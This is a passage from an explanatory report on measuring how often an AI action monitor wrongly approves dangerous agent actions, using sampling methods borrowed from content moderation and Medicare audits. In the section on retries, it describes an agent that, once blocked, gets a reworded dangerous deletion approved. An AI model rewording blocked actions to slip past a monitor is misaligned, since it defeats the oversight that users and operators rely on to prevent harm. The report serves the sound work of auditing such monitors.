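The low-risk stratum accounts for 82% of the remaining variance, even though it contains fewer than a third of the misses and gets most of the labels. The high-risk sample will typically contain about 11 misses, enough for a reasonable estimate of that stratum's total. The low-risk sample will contain none about two thirds of the time, and each miss it does contain adds 59 to the estimate. When it contains none, the usual formula gives the low-risk stratum a variance of zero, which makes the estimate look too precise. By the rule of three,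 the stratum could still contain up to 178 misses.

With Neyman allocation, the standard error of the miss rate is about 7 percentage points, compared with 11 for a simple random sample. Pooling four weeks of approvals would reduce this standard error to about 3.5 points, if nothing changed over that period. The count of caught dangerous actions contributes much less error, because relabelling 200 of the 813 blocks estimates it to within about 25, which alone would move the miss rate by less than a point.

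A better risk score, one that put 75 of the 85 misses in the high-risk stratum, would reduce the standard error to about 30, as would doubling the number of labels. Disagreement between auto mode's two stages is a weaker score but requires no extra work. It marks about 8,100 approvals, including 52 of the 85 misses, and Neyman allocation based on it gives a standard error of about 53.

Using an uninformative score to target the sample makes the estimate less precise than simple random sampling would. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which concerns checks on outsourced model training, reports simulations in which targeted sampling needed more checks than uniform sampling when the risk signal carried no information. If the score in the running example were no better than chance, an equal split would give a standard error of 90, compared with 65 for a simple random sample. The Neyman quotas, which keep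 more labels in the large stratum, would give about 70.

Neyman allocation also requires knowing roughly how common misses are in each stratum, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used an AI judge's confidence to estimate this for 19 question-answering systems. Compared with quotas proportional to stratum size, the resulting quotas reduced mean squared error by 49.5% in the best case and increased it by 71.7% in the worst. In the worst case, the judge gave almost full confidence to the answers in its top stratum, so that stratum's quota fell from 25 labels to 5, but human annotators had accepted only 77% of those answers.

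Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional quotas. This is sensible when the outcome is common, but it barely helps with rare misses. In the running example, proportional quotas would allocate only 40 labels to the high-risk stratum and reduce the standard error only from 65 to 64.

A pilot sample is a better guide to which records to label than the judge's confidence is. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), Liu and colleagues audit labels that AI models assigned to LinkedIn records, in two waves. For one set of labels, the 350-record pilot found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the second wave sampled only records the model hadn't flagged. For another set, the errors were more balanced, and the second wave used Neyman allocation across flagged and unflagged records. But reusing pilot labels in the final estimate can make it look too certain. When the two waves were pooled,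 nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. An operator who audits every week can avoid this by setting each week's quotas from earlier weeks' labels.

### Sampling whole sessions

A reviewer who has read a session to judge one action can judge the others in it quickly, so it is tempting to sample whole sessions. But actions from the same session share a user, a task and often the same ambiguous instruction, and 20 labels from one session are worth less than 20 from separate sessions. The design effect measures the loss:

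design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

Here k is the number of labelled actions per session, and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two actions in the same session. The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. If the auditor relabels 100 sessions with 20 approvals each and r is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. The 2,000 labels are then equivalent to about 1,026 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 65 to about 91. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates a design effect of 3.4 for groups of 25 test prompts with a correlation of 0.1.

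Auditors who ignore the correlation will report intervals that are too narrow. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated classifiers tested on several texts from each person. Even with about three texts per person, a 95% interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true value about 92% of the time. Anglin recommends using the effective sample size in the Wilson interval, with a further adjustment when there are few people. For an action monitor, that adjustment depends on the number of sessions.

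Session sampling can still be the better choice if it saves enough labeling time. Suppose the first action in a session takes ten minutes to judge and each further one takes a minute. A session of 20 actions then takes 29 minutes and gives about as much information as 10 independent labels. In the same time, a reviewer could judge only about 3 actions from different sessions.

When the auditor samples only a few actions from each session, the weights have to account for session length. If the auditor draws five approvals per session, each approval in a session with 200 approvals has a one in 40 chance of selection once that session is chosen, while every approval in a session with five is selected. Without weights, short sessions would count for too much, which would understate the miss rate if misses are more common in long sessions.

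Retries are even more strongly correlated, because an agent that retries after a block is often attempting nearly the same thing. If the monitor blocks a dangerous deletion and then approves a reworded version, the log contains one catch and one miss, even though the files were deleted. With a 17% miss rate and independent decisions, a dangerous action would get through auto mode 43% of the time if the agent kept trying until its third consecutive block. If the monitor always decides related attempts the same way, the figure stays at 17%. An auditor should therefore group a block and its retries into one episode, and report both the miss rate per action and the number of dangerous episodes that ended in an approval. The auditor should also sample approvals that follow a block at a high rate, since some of them are probably blocked actions in another form.

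### Choosing the strata

For an action monitor, an auditor needs at least these strata:

| Stratum | Groups | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approved, blocked, flagged | Misses and false blocks occur in different groups |
| Tool | Shell commands, web requests, outside services, subagents, files outside the project | A random sample may barely touch a rarely used tool |
| Transcript length | Short, medium, long | Long sessions contain more text that could pass for consent |
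| Monitor version | Each combination of model and prompt | An average over versions may describe none of them |
| No verdict | Each recorded cause | There is no decision to grade, but the action may have run |

Rare groups are the main reason for fixing the number of labels in each stratum. *ProxyGuard* (2026), a study of methods for releasing private data, points out that getting 500 records from a subgroup that makes up 2% of the population may take about 25,000 random records. In the running example, 1,000 random approvals would include about 20 for a tool that accounts for 2% of approvals. Even if none of the 20 were misses, the upper bound from the rule of three would be a 15% error rate among that tool's approvals.

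Crossing all the categories would create too many strata. Three decisions, five tools, three lengths and two versions already make 90, with about 22 labels each. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with a budget of 100 labels. Ten score bins per task group produced 40 strata, 30 of them with only two labels. Using five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate. It is better to set quotas on the few categories that matter most and use the rest only to break down the results.

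Some labels should always go to actions drawn uniformly at random from the whole log. A risk score can be low for some of the same actions the monitor misses, especially if both come from similar models. If the auditor never samples low-scoring actions, their selection probability is zero and weighting cannot correct for their absence from the estimate. Random draws also keep results comparable from week to week when the score changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random, or from a stratified sample, for this reason.

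Reserving 500 of the 2,000 labels would be reasonable. On average those 500 would contain fewer than one miss, so they can't measure the miss rate on their own. But they give every logged action a known chance of selection. The weights must then reflect both ways an action could enter the sample.

Even a random sample will omit actions whose text was never stored. Organisations that leave command logging off in Claude Code may do different work from those that turn it on. Suppose there are 500 dangerous actions, 300 from organisations that log the text and 200 from organisations that don't. If the monitor misses 36 of the 300 and 49 of the 200, the auditor would estimate a miss rate of 12%, while the true rate is 17%. Redaction can have a similar effect on individual actions. If the logging software removes secrets from commands, reviewers may be unable to judge cases in which an agent sent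 a secret somewhere it shouldn't have.

An auditor can at least report what share of the log reviewers could read, and compare tools, session lengths and monitor versions between the readable and unreadable parts. A close match is only weak evidence that the miss rates are similar, since two groups with the same tools and approval rate can still have very different miss rates. Customers' staff could also relabel a random sample on their own systems and share only the counts. That would extend the audit to customers who keep their commands private, if they are willing to do the work.

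## How content moderation audits its decisions

Social media platforms face the auditor's problem on a much larger scale. They let through billions of posts and videos, very few of which break the rules, and nobody can check them all. In 2018, Facebook began publishing estimates of what it had missed. Labeling posts has caused more trouble than sampling them, and the published rates have moved several times because reviewers got new training or the rules changed.

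### Measuring what gets through

Meta's main measure is prevalence, the estimated number of views of violating content divided by the estimated number of views of all content. A prevalence of 0.07% to 0.09% means that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views showed a violation (Schultz and Rosen, 2018, *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*). Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once (Facebook, 2019).

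Facebook's reviewers label the whole post behind each sampled view, even if the viewer saw only part of it. Facebook samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and it publishes its estimate with a 95% range. It also audits its reviewers and adjusts the estimate for their mistakes. In 2018 the sample left out comments, search results and some less prominent parts of the site, much as a monitor's log leaves out exempt actions.

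YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which Google's *Transparency Report* defines as the proportion of video views that violate YouTube's guidelines, excluding spam. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) reviews the method at Google's request and expense. A classifier gives each video a risk score, and YouTube divides views into four groups by score, with a fifth for videos that have no score yet. Trained reviewers judge thousands of sampled views a day. YouTube resets each group's share of the sample daily, using the violation rates of the previous 90 days. For the first quarter of 2021, it estimated the rate at 0.18%, plus or minus 0.01 percentage points.

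That precision requires many labels. In Barnett's worked example, reviewers judge 4,000 views a day and the true rate is 0.2%. A single day's estimate has a margin of error of about 0.11 percentage points, more than half the rate. Averaging over 91 days, or 364,000 labels, reduces the margin to about 0.011 points. The operator in the running example, with 2,000 labels a week and the two-stratum design described earlier, would collect 26,000 labels in a quarter. Even if nothing changed in that time, the margin would be about 27% of the estimated number of misses, compared with 6% for YouTube.

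The most recent prevalence figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) show how much the measure can move in half a year:

| Violation | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
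| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

The closest counterpart to prevalence for an action monitor is the error rate among approvals. Both depend on how many violations are attempted. If Meta is right about the violent content, its filters may have worked as well in June as in December, even though prevalence rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram.

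To calculate its miss rate, a platform has to combine prevalence with a count of what it removed. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes the calculation, which divides the violations the platform acted on by all violations. But platforms measure prevalence in views and removals in posts, and nobody knows how many views a removed post would have had. The operator of an action monitor can count catches and misses in the same unit, because each log entry is one action.

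### When the labels change

On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. These are 95% ranges, and they don't overlap. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which changed how people labeled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) gives a similar explanation for a rise in graphic content on Facebook. Such ranges mainly account for random sampling error, so they don't reveal shifts in reviewers' standards.

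A new rule can also raise the violative view rate. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling raised it slightly in 2025.

Part of the fall in nudity on Facebook in 2026 could also be due to a change in measurement. Meta had announced in March that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If they did, both enforcement and measurement changed between the two figures. Meta credits enforcement and may be right, but the prevalence figures alone can't show how much of the fall came from each change.

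When reviewers get new instructions, an operator can measure the effect on its estimates with a modest amount of extra work. Some reviewers label one week's sample under the old instructions, and others label the same sample under the new ones. The difference between the two estimates shows how much of any later shift comes from the change in labeling.

### What outside reviewers checked

Facebook set up the Data Transparency Advisory Group in 2018 to assess the measures in its first two enforcement reports. According to Princeton University (2019), the group had seven experts in measurement and in how institutions earn legitimacy, with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler of Yale as chairs. According to Facebook's summary, *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), the group judged the metrics reasonable, compared prevalence to the way governments measure crime, and recommended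 that Facebook publish more metrics. Judging that Facebook chose sensible things to measure doesn't establish that the numbers were right.

The accounting firm EY concluded that Meta's content moderation metrics for the last quarter of 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under the specified criteria, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). Meta's *CSER 02 Assessment Scope* (2022) lists the controls EY assessed, which cover how Meta governs the process, collects the data, moves them through its systems, adds them up and monitors the results. An opinion of this kind is mostly about whether the metrics were compiled correctly. If reviewers consistently misjudged one kind of post and Meta's systems added up their labels correctly, the total could still be fairly stated.

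In his review of YouTube, Barnett called the sampling "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound", but he didn't evaluate the classifier or the quality of the reviewers' decisions. He had no access to the underlying data or code and relied on YouTube's documents and conversations with its staff.

An action monitor could use all three kinds of review, but a slow one would soon be out of date. Meta's *10 Years of Transparency Reporting* (2023) shows that Meta selected EY in November 2020 and published the results eighteen months later, in May 2022. Anthropic changed the default model behind auto mode within nine months of its first published measurements. A review of the audit procedure would stay current longer than a review of one monitor's error rates.

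Meta also periodically counts its enforcement actions with a second, independent system to find large errors in its accounting, as its *Getting better at measurement* describes. An operator could use almost the same check on an action monitor by counting the commands that the agent's tools ran and comparing the total with the approvals and exemptions in the log. This takes less work because it needs no labels, and it would expose actions that ran without leaving a log entry.

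### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation at least once a year. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months. The reports must describe any automated moderation and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" (Article 15(1)(e)). The Act doesn't define either term.

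Wei and colleagues argue that regulators should read "accuracy" as precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that broke the rules. Recall is the share of violations that the platform removed, or one minus the miss rate. In the running example, literal accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is 99.52% (99,517 out of 100,000). A monitor that approved everything would score 99.50%. Wei and colleagues also warn that platforms could choose whichever metric makes them look best, and that a single summary figure doesn't show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

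The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for transparency reports, including a section on automated moderation and indicators of its accuracy. Platforms previously reported in incompatible formats, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The templates now require breakdowns by type of content, member state and month, and the first reports in the new format were due at the end of February 2026. The European Commission says it is now easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms.

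Error rates are harder to compare than volumes. Here are some figures that could all go by the name "error rate", for the same monitor in the same week:

| What the figure measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all decisions | 483 of 100,000 | 0.48% |
| Wrongful blocks among all actions | 398 of 100,000 | 0.40% |
| Wrongful blocks among all blocks | 398 of 813 | 49% |
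| Misses among approvals | 85 of 99,187 | 0.086% |
| Misses among dangerous actions | 85 of 500 | 17% |

A moderation error rate depends on whether mistakes are divided by removals or by all content, as Meta's voluntary reports show. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that about 90% of its removals were correct, as Social Media Today noted, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content produced. Mistakes were therefore about 10% of removals but under 0.1% of all content, which is consistent if Meta removed less than about 1% of all content. By the end of June 2026, precision (the share of removals that were correct) averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so about one removal in eleven or twelve was a mistake.

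Figures from two platforms may not be comparable even if both use the same formula. Precision depends on who labels the sample. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company may have two people judge a removal, with a third to break ties, whereas another platform might rely on one reviewer who sees the original decision. Recall depends even more on the sample, because a platform that tests its filter on violations it already knows about will get a high figure no matter how many others it has missed.

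Quarterly averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. If false positives double for three days in a 90-day quarter, the quarterly total rises by only about 3%. Operators who report error rates by quarter should still check daily block counts, where a bug like this would be obvious.

### Appeals and overrides

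Platforms also learn about mistakes from user appeals. If a reviewer agrees that a removed post was harmless, the platform restores it and has found a wrongful removal with little effort. But the users who appeal aren't a random sample. Suppose users contest 100 of the 398 wrongful blocks in the running example and 25 of the 415 correct ones, and a reviewer decides every case correctly. The reviewer overturns 80% of contested blocks, although only 49% of all blocks were wrong. The overturned blocks make up 12% of all blocks. If the operator then makes the appeal button harder to find and half as many users appeal, that figure falls to 6% even though the monitor hasn't improved.

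When a user overrides an action monitor, there is usually no reviewer, so the user who wanted the action decides whether the block was right. Some overrides will therefore be correct blocks that an impatient user dismissed, and an auditor should relabel a sample of overrides before counting them as false blocks. A decision can also be reversed because the policy changed, even if it was correct when made. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* records that the company clarified its nudity policy in late 2020 and restored some images it had removed.

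Appeals reveal far less about wrongful approvals than about wrongful removals, because the person who posted a violation has no reason to complain that it stayed up. Other users can report it, and in 2018 Facebook was extending its appeals so that people could also challenge decisions to leave reported content up. An agent's session rarely has an audience, so a dangerous action that the monitor approves can easily go unreported.

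Even a large number of user reports can't show how many violations everyone missed. In early 2018, Facebook acted on 1.9 million pieces of terrorist propaganda and had found 99.5% of them before any user reported them. Schultz and Rosen caution that this figure leaves out violations Facebook failed to detect altogether, so the miss rate could have been higher than 0.5%. If both Facebook and its users had missed another 1.9 million pieces, the figure would still have been 99.5%.

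### Letting a model label the sample

Human labels are slow and expensive, and platforms have started to replace most of them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples content with a probability that depends on views and a risk score, then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. The sample contains 6 to 11 times as many violations as one drawn by views alone. A language model reads each sampled item along with the written policy and returns a label, a short reason and its confidence.

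Depending on the policy, Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day, which lets it detect weekly changes of about 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. At 100,000 labels a day, the operator in the running example could label all 99,187 of a week's approvals in one day, so it would hardly need to sample. Each label would probably cost the operator more, though, because Pinterest's model typically reads about 3,000 tokens of policy and 400 per image, while the record of a long agent session can be far longer.

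With that many labels, the labeler's mistakes become the main problem. Suppose a model flags 90% of the misses among the approvals, but also flags 0.1% of the harmless approvals as dangerous. It will flag about 76 of the 85 misses and 99 harmless approvals, or about 176 in total. The estimated miss rate then rises from 17% to 30%, even if the count of caught dangerous actions is correct. Dobi and colleagues find the same effect for rare violations, and they tune their instructions mainly to avoid false positives. An operator could also have people check every flagged approval, since 176 is a manageable number for a week. This would remove the false positives but would not recover the misses that the model did not flag.

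Pinterest checks its labeler against people in several ways. Before a new metric goes live, the model's estimate must come close enough to one based on the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people relabel a random subsample every day, and the model regularly takes a test on items that policy experts have labeled. Dobi and colleagues compared several labelers with a single trained reviewer on such test sets, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

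| Labeler | First policy area | Second policy area |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.4 points | +2.7 points |
| Majority of three language models | −1.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −8.8 points | −4.1 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |

Three models voting together did almost as well as one person, and single models varied widely. But these test sets can't show whether a model is accurate enough for a rare violation. They contain many borderline cases, on which false positive rates differ by whole percentage points. On ordinary traffic, a false positive rate of 0.1% is enough to distort the estimate. The daily random subsample is better suited to checking for this. By the rule of three, people would have to check about 3,000 harmless items and find no false positives to show that the model's rate is below 0.1%.

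The expert test set is more useful for finding out why a figure has changed. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, use it in two checks. They rerun the same model with the same instructions on an old version of the set, and any significant change points to a technical fault. They also test the model on newly added items, and a drop suggests that the content has changed in ways the model can't handle. When the policy changes, experts relabel the existing set under the new rules, which shows how many items changed category before anyone changes the model. These methods would also work for an action monitor. If experts had relabeled Anthropic's 52 overeager actions after the company relaxed its rule on pushes to the main branch, they could have counted how many of the original misses had become correct approvals.

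Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, day-to-day variation in the measured violation rate comes less from sampling error than from ambiguous rules and shifts in what people post, so more labels don't always help. When an alert goes off, Pinterest relabels the same items and sends the violations that most influence the estimate to experts before it accepts that the rate has really changed.

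### Views, permission and harm

A reviewer can often judge a post from its content and the written rules, though context matters in some cases, such as when somebody shares a violent image to condemn it. One judgement on a popular post also covers millions of views. Judgements about AI actions don't carry over between sessions in the same way, because the same command to overwrite a branch may be fine when the user asked for it and dangerous when the user asked only for a summary of recent changes.

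Platforms can also limit the damage after a mistake. If Facebook removes a violating post a day late, it still prevents all later views, which lowers prevalence. If a monitor wrongly approves deleting a database, the data may be gone before anyone reviews the approval. Monitors that review completed actions can still raise alerts, but an audit should count those alerts separately from blocks that prevented the action.

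Meta and YouTube weight violations by views because they treat a view as a rough unit of harm. Schultz and Rosen state this assumption explicitly and limit it to violations in the same category. For an action monitor, an unweighted count treats losing a scratch file and losing a customer database as equal. Suppose that 15 of the 500 dangerous actions are severe, and that the monitor misses 5 of those and 80 of the 485 minor ones. The unweighted miss rate is 17%. The weighted miss rate is 20% if a severe action counts as much as 10 minor ones, and 29% if it counts as much as 100.

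Platforms weight by view counts, but an operator has to choose its own weights. The operator should set them before the audit and also publish the unweighted rate, so that nobody can adjust the weights afterwards to improve the result. It should also report severe actions separately, because with only 15 a week, the weighted rate depends heavily on a few cases. To sample severe actions more often, the operator has to guess their severity before anyone reads them, for example from the tool used and the system it affects.

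## How medical coding audits its decisions

Medical coding is closer to action monitoring than content moderation is in one respect, because a coder has to read a long record to decide a single case. Coders turn a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, which insurers use to calculate payments. In the US, a hospital usually earns more for a pneumonia patient if the record also supports a code for acute respiratory failure. The insurer is overcharged if a coder adds that code without support, and undercharged if the coder overlooks it. Auditors recheck codes against the patient's record. Because money depends on the result, they have had to write rules for handling missing records and for deciding how much to claim back from a small sample of cases.

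### Medicare's national error rate

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people. Each year, CMS draws a stratified random sample of claims to estimate how much of Medicare's traditional fee-for-service spending broke the payment rules, according to its *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)*. CGS Medicare's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Program* gives the sample size as 37,500 claims a year, down from 50,000 before reporting year 2025. The sample includes claims that Medicare refused as well as claims that it paid, according to the program's manual (CMS, 2026). The audit can therefore find wrongful refusals too, just as auditing a monitor's blocks can find actions that it wrongly blocked.

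A review contractor asks the provider for the patient's records, and the provider has 45 days to send them, with extensions if needed. According to Noridian's *CERT Review Process*, reviewers then check that the provider delivered the service or item, that the patient needed it, and that Medicare's own contractor processed the claim correctly. Palmetto GBA's *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT) Question and Answer Fact Sheet* states that a different company handles the statistics. An action monitor's operator could divide the work the same way, so that the people who judge the actions have no say in which ones are sampled.

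CMS (2026) estimated that 6.55% of Medicare fee-for-service spending in fiscal year 2025, or $28.83 billion, was improper, down from 7.66% the year before. The estimate covers claims from July 2023 to June 2024, so the newest were eighteen months old when it was published in January 2026. The rate varied widely by type of claim, from 3.15% for most inpatient hospital care to 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. But hospital care accounted for twice as much improper spending as equipment, because Medicare spends far more on it. Similarly, the tool on which a monitor has its highest error rate may account for few of the monitor's misses if agents rarely use it.

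MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts improper payments across the whole program at $56.7 billion for the same fiscal year. CMS warns against reading such figures as estimates of fraud. An improper payment can be too high, too low, or impossible to judge from the available information.

### When the record is missing

If the provider sends no records, reviewers class the claim as "no documentation" and count it as an error, even though the patient may have needed the treatment and the price may have been right, according to an archived version of the same CMS page. Providers know they have to keep records, and if CMS dropped undocumented claims from the sample, a provider could avoid an error by not replying.

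The corresponding rule for an action monitor would count an approval as an error unless the log shows that the policy allowed it. Applied to a whole log, this rule would greatly overstate the miss rate. Suppose reviewers in the running example can't judge 1% of approvals, or 992 actions, because the log omits what the user asked for. The other approvals contain about 84 misses. Adding all 992 to those misses would raise the estimated miss rate from 17% to 72%. CMS can use the strict rule because improper payments are fairly common and missing records don't far outnumber them.

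The "unknown payment" is a better model. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, defines it as a payment that an agency can't classify as proper or improper because documentation is missing or insufficient. Federal agencies have to disclose these payments. An operator could likewise treat the 992 approvals as unknown and report the miss rate as a range. In the example, the miss rate would be between 17% and 72%, depending on how many of the 992 approvals were dangerous.

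The auditor also needs to know whether the monitor received context that is missing from the log. Suppose the policy allows a deletion only with the user's consent, and the monitor approved one for which the log contains no consent. If the monitor received the consent but the logging software dropped it, the approval was correct. If the monitor never received it, the approval was an error, even if the user had consented elsewhere, because the monitor had no evidence of consent. Recording the identifiers of the messages the monitor received would help distinguish these cases without storing private text.

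### Claiming money back from a sample

CERT estimates a national rate, but other audits recover money from particular providers. The Inspector General's office distributes free software called RAT-STATS, which draws random samples and calculates estimates from them. In a typical audit, reviewers check a random sample of a provider's claims and use the average overpayment to estimate the total for all of its claims. The office usually recommends recovering the lower limit of a two-sided 90% confidence interval for that total. If the interval is accurate, the recommended amount exceeds the true overpayment about 5% of the time.

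For N claims, of which the auditor checks n and finds an average overpayment x̄ with standard deviation s, the lower limit is

N × (x̄ − t × s/√n)

where t is about 1.66 for a sample of 100. Suppose a hospital submitted 10,000 claims, and the auditor finds that 10 out of 100 sampled claims were overpaid by $500 each. The average overpayment is $50 per claim, so the best estimate of the total is $500,000. The standard deviation is about $151, and the lower limit comes to about $250,000. If the auditor had checked 400 claims and found 40 overpaid by the same amount, the best estimate would still be $500,000 but the lower limit would rise to about $380,000. Under this practice the auditor bears the cost of a small sample, since the hospital gets the benefit of the doubt.

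An operator that copied this practice would report the lower limit for the monitor's misses, which could make the monitor look safer than it is. Suppose the operator relabels 2,000 approvals and finds two misses. The estimate for the week is 99 misses, with a 90% interval from about 18 to 312. (With so few misses, the symmetrical formula above would give a negative lower limit, so this interval uses the Poisson distribution.) If the monitor caught 415 dangerous actions that week, its miss rate is between 4% and 43%. The lower limit is suitable for proving that the monitor makes mistakes, but an operator who wants to claim that the monitor is still safe enough should report the upper limit.

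### Medicare Advantage and the choice of baseline

Medicare Advantage pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member, and the sum is larger if the member's diagnosis codes indicate worse health, so insurers gain from extra diagnoses. CMS estimates that 6.09% of these payments were improper in fiscal year 2025, up from 5.61%, mainly because insurers didn't provide enough documentation for diagnoses (Becker's, *Medicare fee-for-service improper payments hit $28.8B*). CMS checks for unsupported diagnoses through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits, which compare the diagnoses with members' medical records.

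In February 2023, CMS issued a rule that let it extrapolate from a sample of members to a wider group. According to the National Law Review, the agency was vague about whether that group would be everyone under a contract or only some members. The rule also dropped a planned correction, the fee-for-service adjuster. The dispute over it matters for any audit that compares an error rate with a baseline.

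CMS sets the payment for each diagnosis using the costs of patients in traditional Medicare, whose codes also contain errors. Suppose diabetes adds $4,000 a year to a patient's costs, but 5% of traditional Medicare patients with a diabetes code don't have the disease. The average extra cost per coded patient is then $3,800, and CMS pays insurers $3,800 per code. An insurer with 100 coded members, five of them wrongly coded, receives $380,000, which equals the extra cost of its 95 diabetic members. If an audit takes back the payments for the five wrong codes, the insurer is $19,000 short. The adjuster would have allowed for the errors in traditional Medicare's codes. According to Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule*, CMS argued that other coding adjustments made the adjuster unnecessary and that the law's requirement of equivalence between traditional Medicare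 and Medicare Advantage didn't apply to these audits.

The insurer Humana sued, and a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025. CMS's 2023 reasons for dropping the adjuster differed from those it gave in 2018, according to Mintz (2025). The court also found that insurers had relied on the old position for years, as Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS's 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits* recounts. Law firms and consultants disagreed about the consequences. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* treats the decision as a bar on extrapolation, while Milliman, an actuarial firm, describes a return to the 2012 standard and considers the underlying dispute unresolved.

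The government appealed in November 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Humana Inc et al v Kennedy et al*. A scheduling order in the Fifth Circuit's *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) set oral argument for 5 October 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. CMS proposed new changes to the audits on 16 November. EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026) reports estimated average collections of about $9 billion per payment year and a public comment period ending 19 January 2027.

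Whoever wins, the statistical point behind the adjuster is sound and applies to action monitors. Suppose a single reviewer labeled the validation set and found that the monitor missed 17 of 100 dangerous actions. A panel of three, reading the same set more carefully, would have found six more dangerous actions among the approvals, making 23 misses out of 106, or 22%. If the panel then labels the weekly sample and also finds 22%, the monitor will seem to have got worse than the original 17%, even though it hasn't changed. The operator can avoid this mistake by having the panel relabel part of the validation set first.

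### Gross and net error

Coding auditors distinguish gross error, which counts every wrong code, from net error, which subtracts undercoding from overcoding. Here are three hypothetical coding teams, each with 1,000 records and with every mistake worth the same amount:

| Team | Overcoded | Undercoded | Gross error | Net error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| B | 60 | 55 | 11.5% | +0.5% |
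| C | 100 | 15 | 11.5% | +8.5% |

Team B costs the insurer the same as Team A but gets more than one record in nine wrong. Team C makes as many mistakes as Team B, but only C's suggest bias. If each mistake were equally likely to raise or lower the bill, 115 mistakes would split roughly in half, with a standard deviation of about five. Team B's split is consistent with that, while Team C's is almost eight standard deviations away. Fraud could explain this, but so could software that prompts C's coders to look for additional diagnoses and never to remove any.

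Researchers have found both patterns in real hospitals. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Coding for Medicare Patients under the Prospective-Payment System* (Hsia, Krushat and colleagues, 1988) examined 7,050 records from 239 hospitals, soon after Medicare began paying a fixed price per type of case. Coding errors put 20.8% of patients in the wrong payment group, and 61.7% of those errors favoured the hospital. A follow-up by Hsia and colleagues, covering 1988, found 14.7% of cases in the wrong group, but only about half of those errors favoured the hospital, so the net error had almost disappeared.

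Some audits look for errors in only one direction. *External audit of UnitedHealth senior home visits finds most diagnoses supported* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that, according to the company, an outside review found medical records to support almost 97% of the diagnoses from UnitedHealth's home visits. That figure measures unsupported diagnoses, not diagnoses that the visiting clinicians missed. Two months later, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reported that the Inspector General's office attributed almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to exaggerated diagnoses at one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different sets of diagnoses. Many of the office's recent audits are targeted, as Mintz notes, and an audit of the riskiest codes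 would find more errors than a review of all of them.

A net figure can hide serious errors by an action monitor. Suppose the monitor in the running example missed 398 dangerous actions instead of 85, and still blocked 398 harmless ones. Its net error would be zero, because it would approve exactly 99.5% of actions, the true share of harmless ones. But it would miss 80% of dangerous actions.

The test for an even split of errors doesn't work for action monitors either. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so the monitor has far more opportunities for a false block than for a miss. Even when it performs as validated, it makes 398 false blocks and 85 misses, so an uneven split doesn't by itself show a bias toward blocking. An auditor should instead compare the miss rate and the false block rate with their validation values.

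### Accuracy targets and second coders

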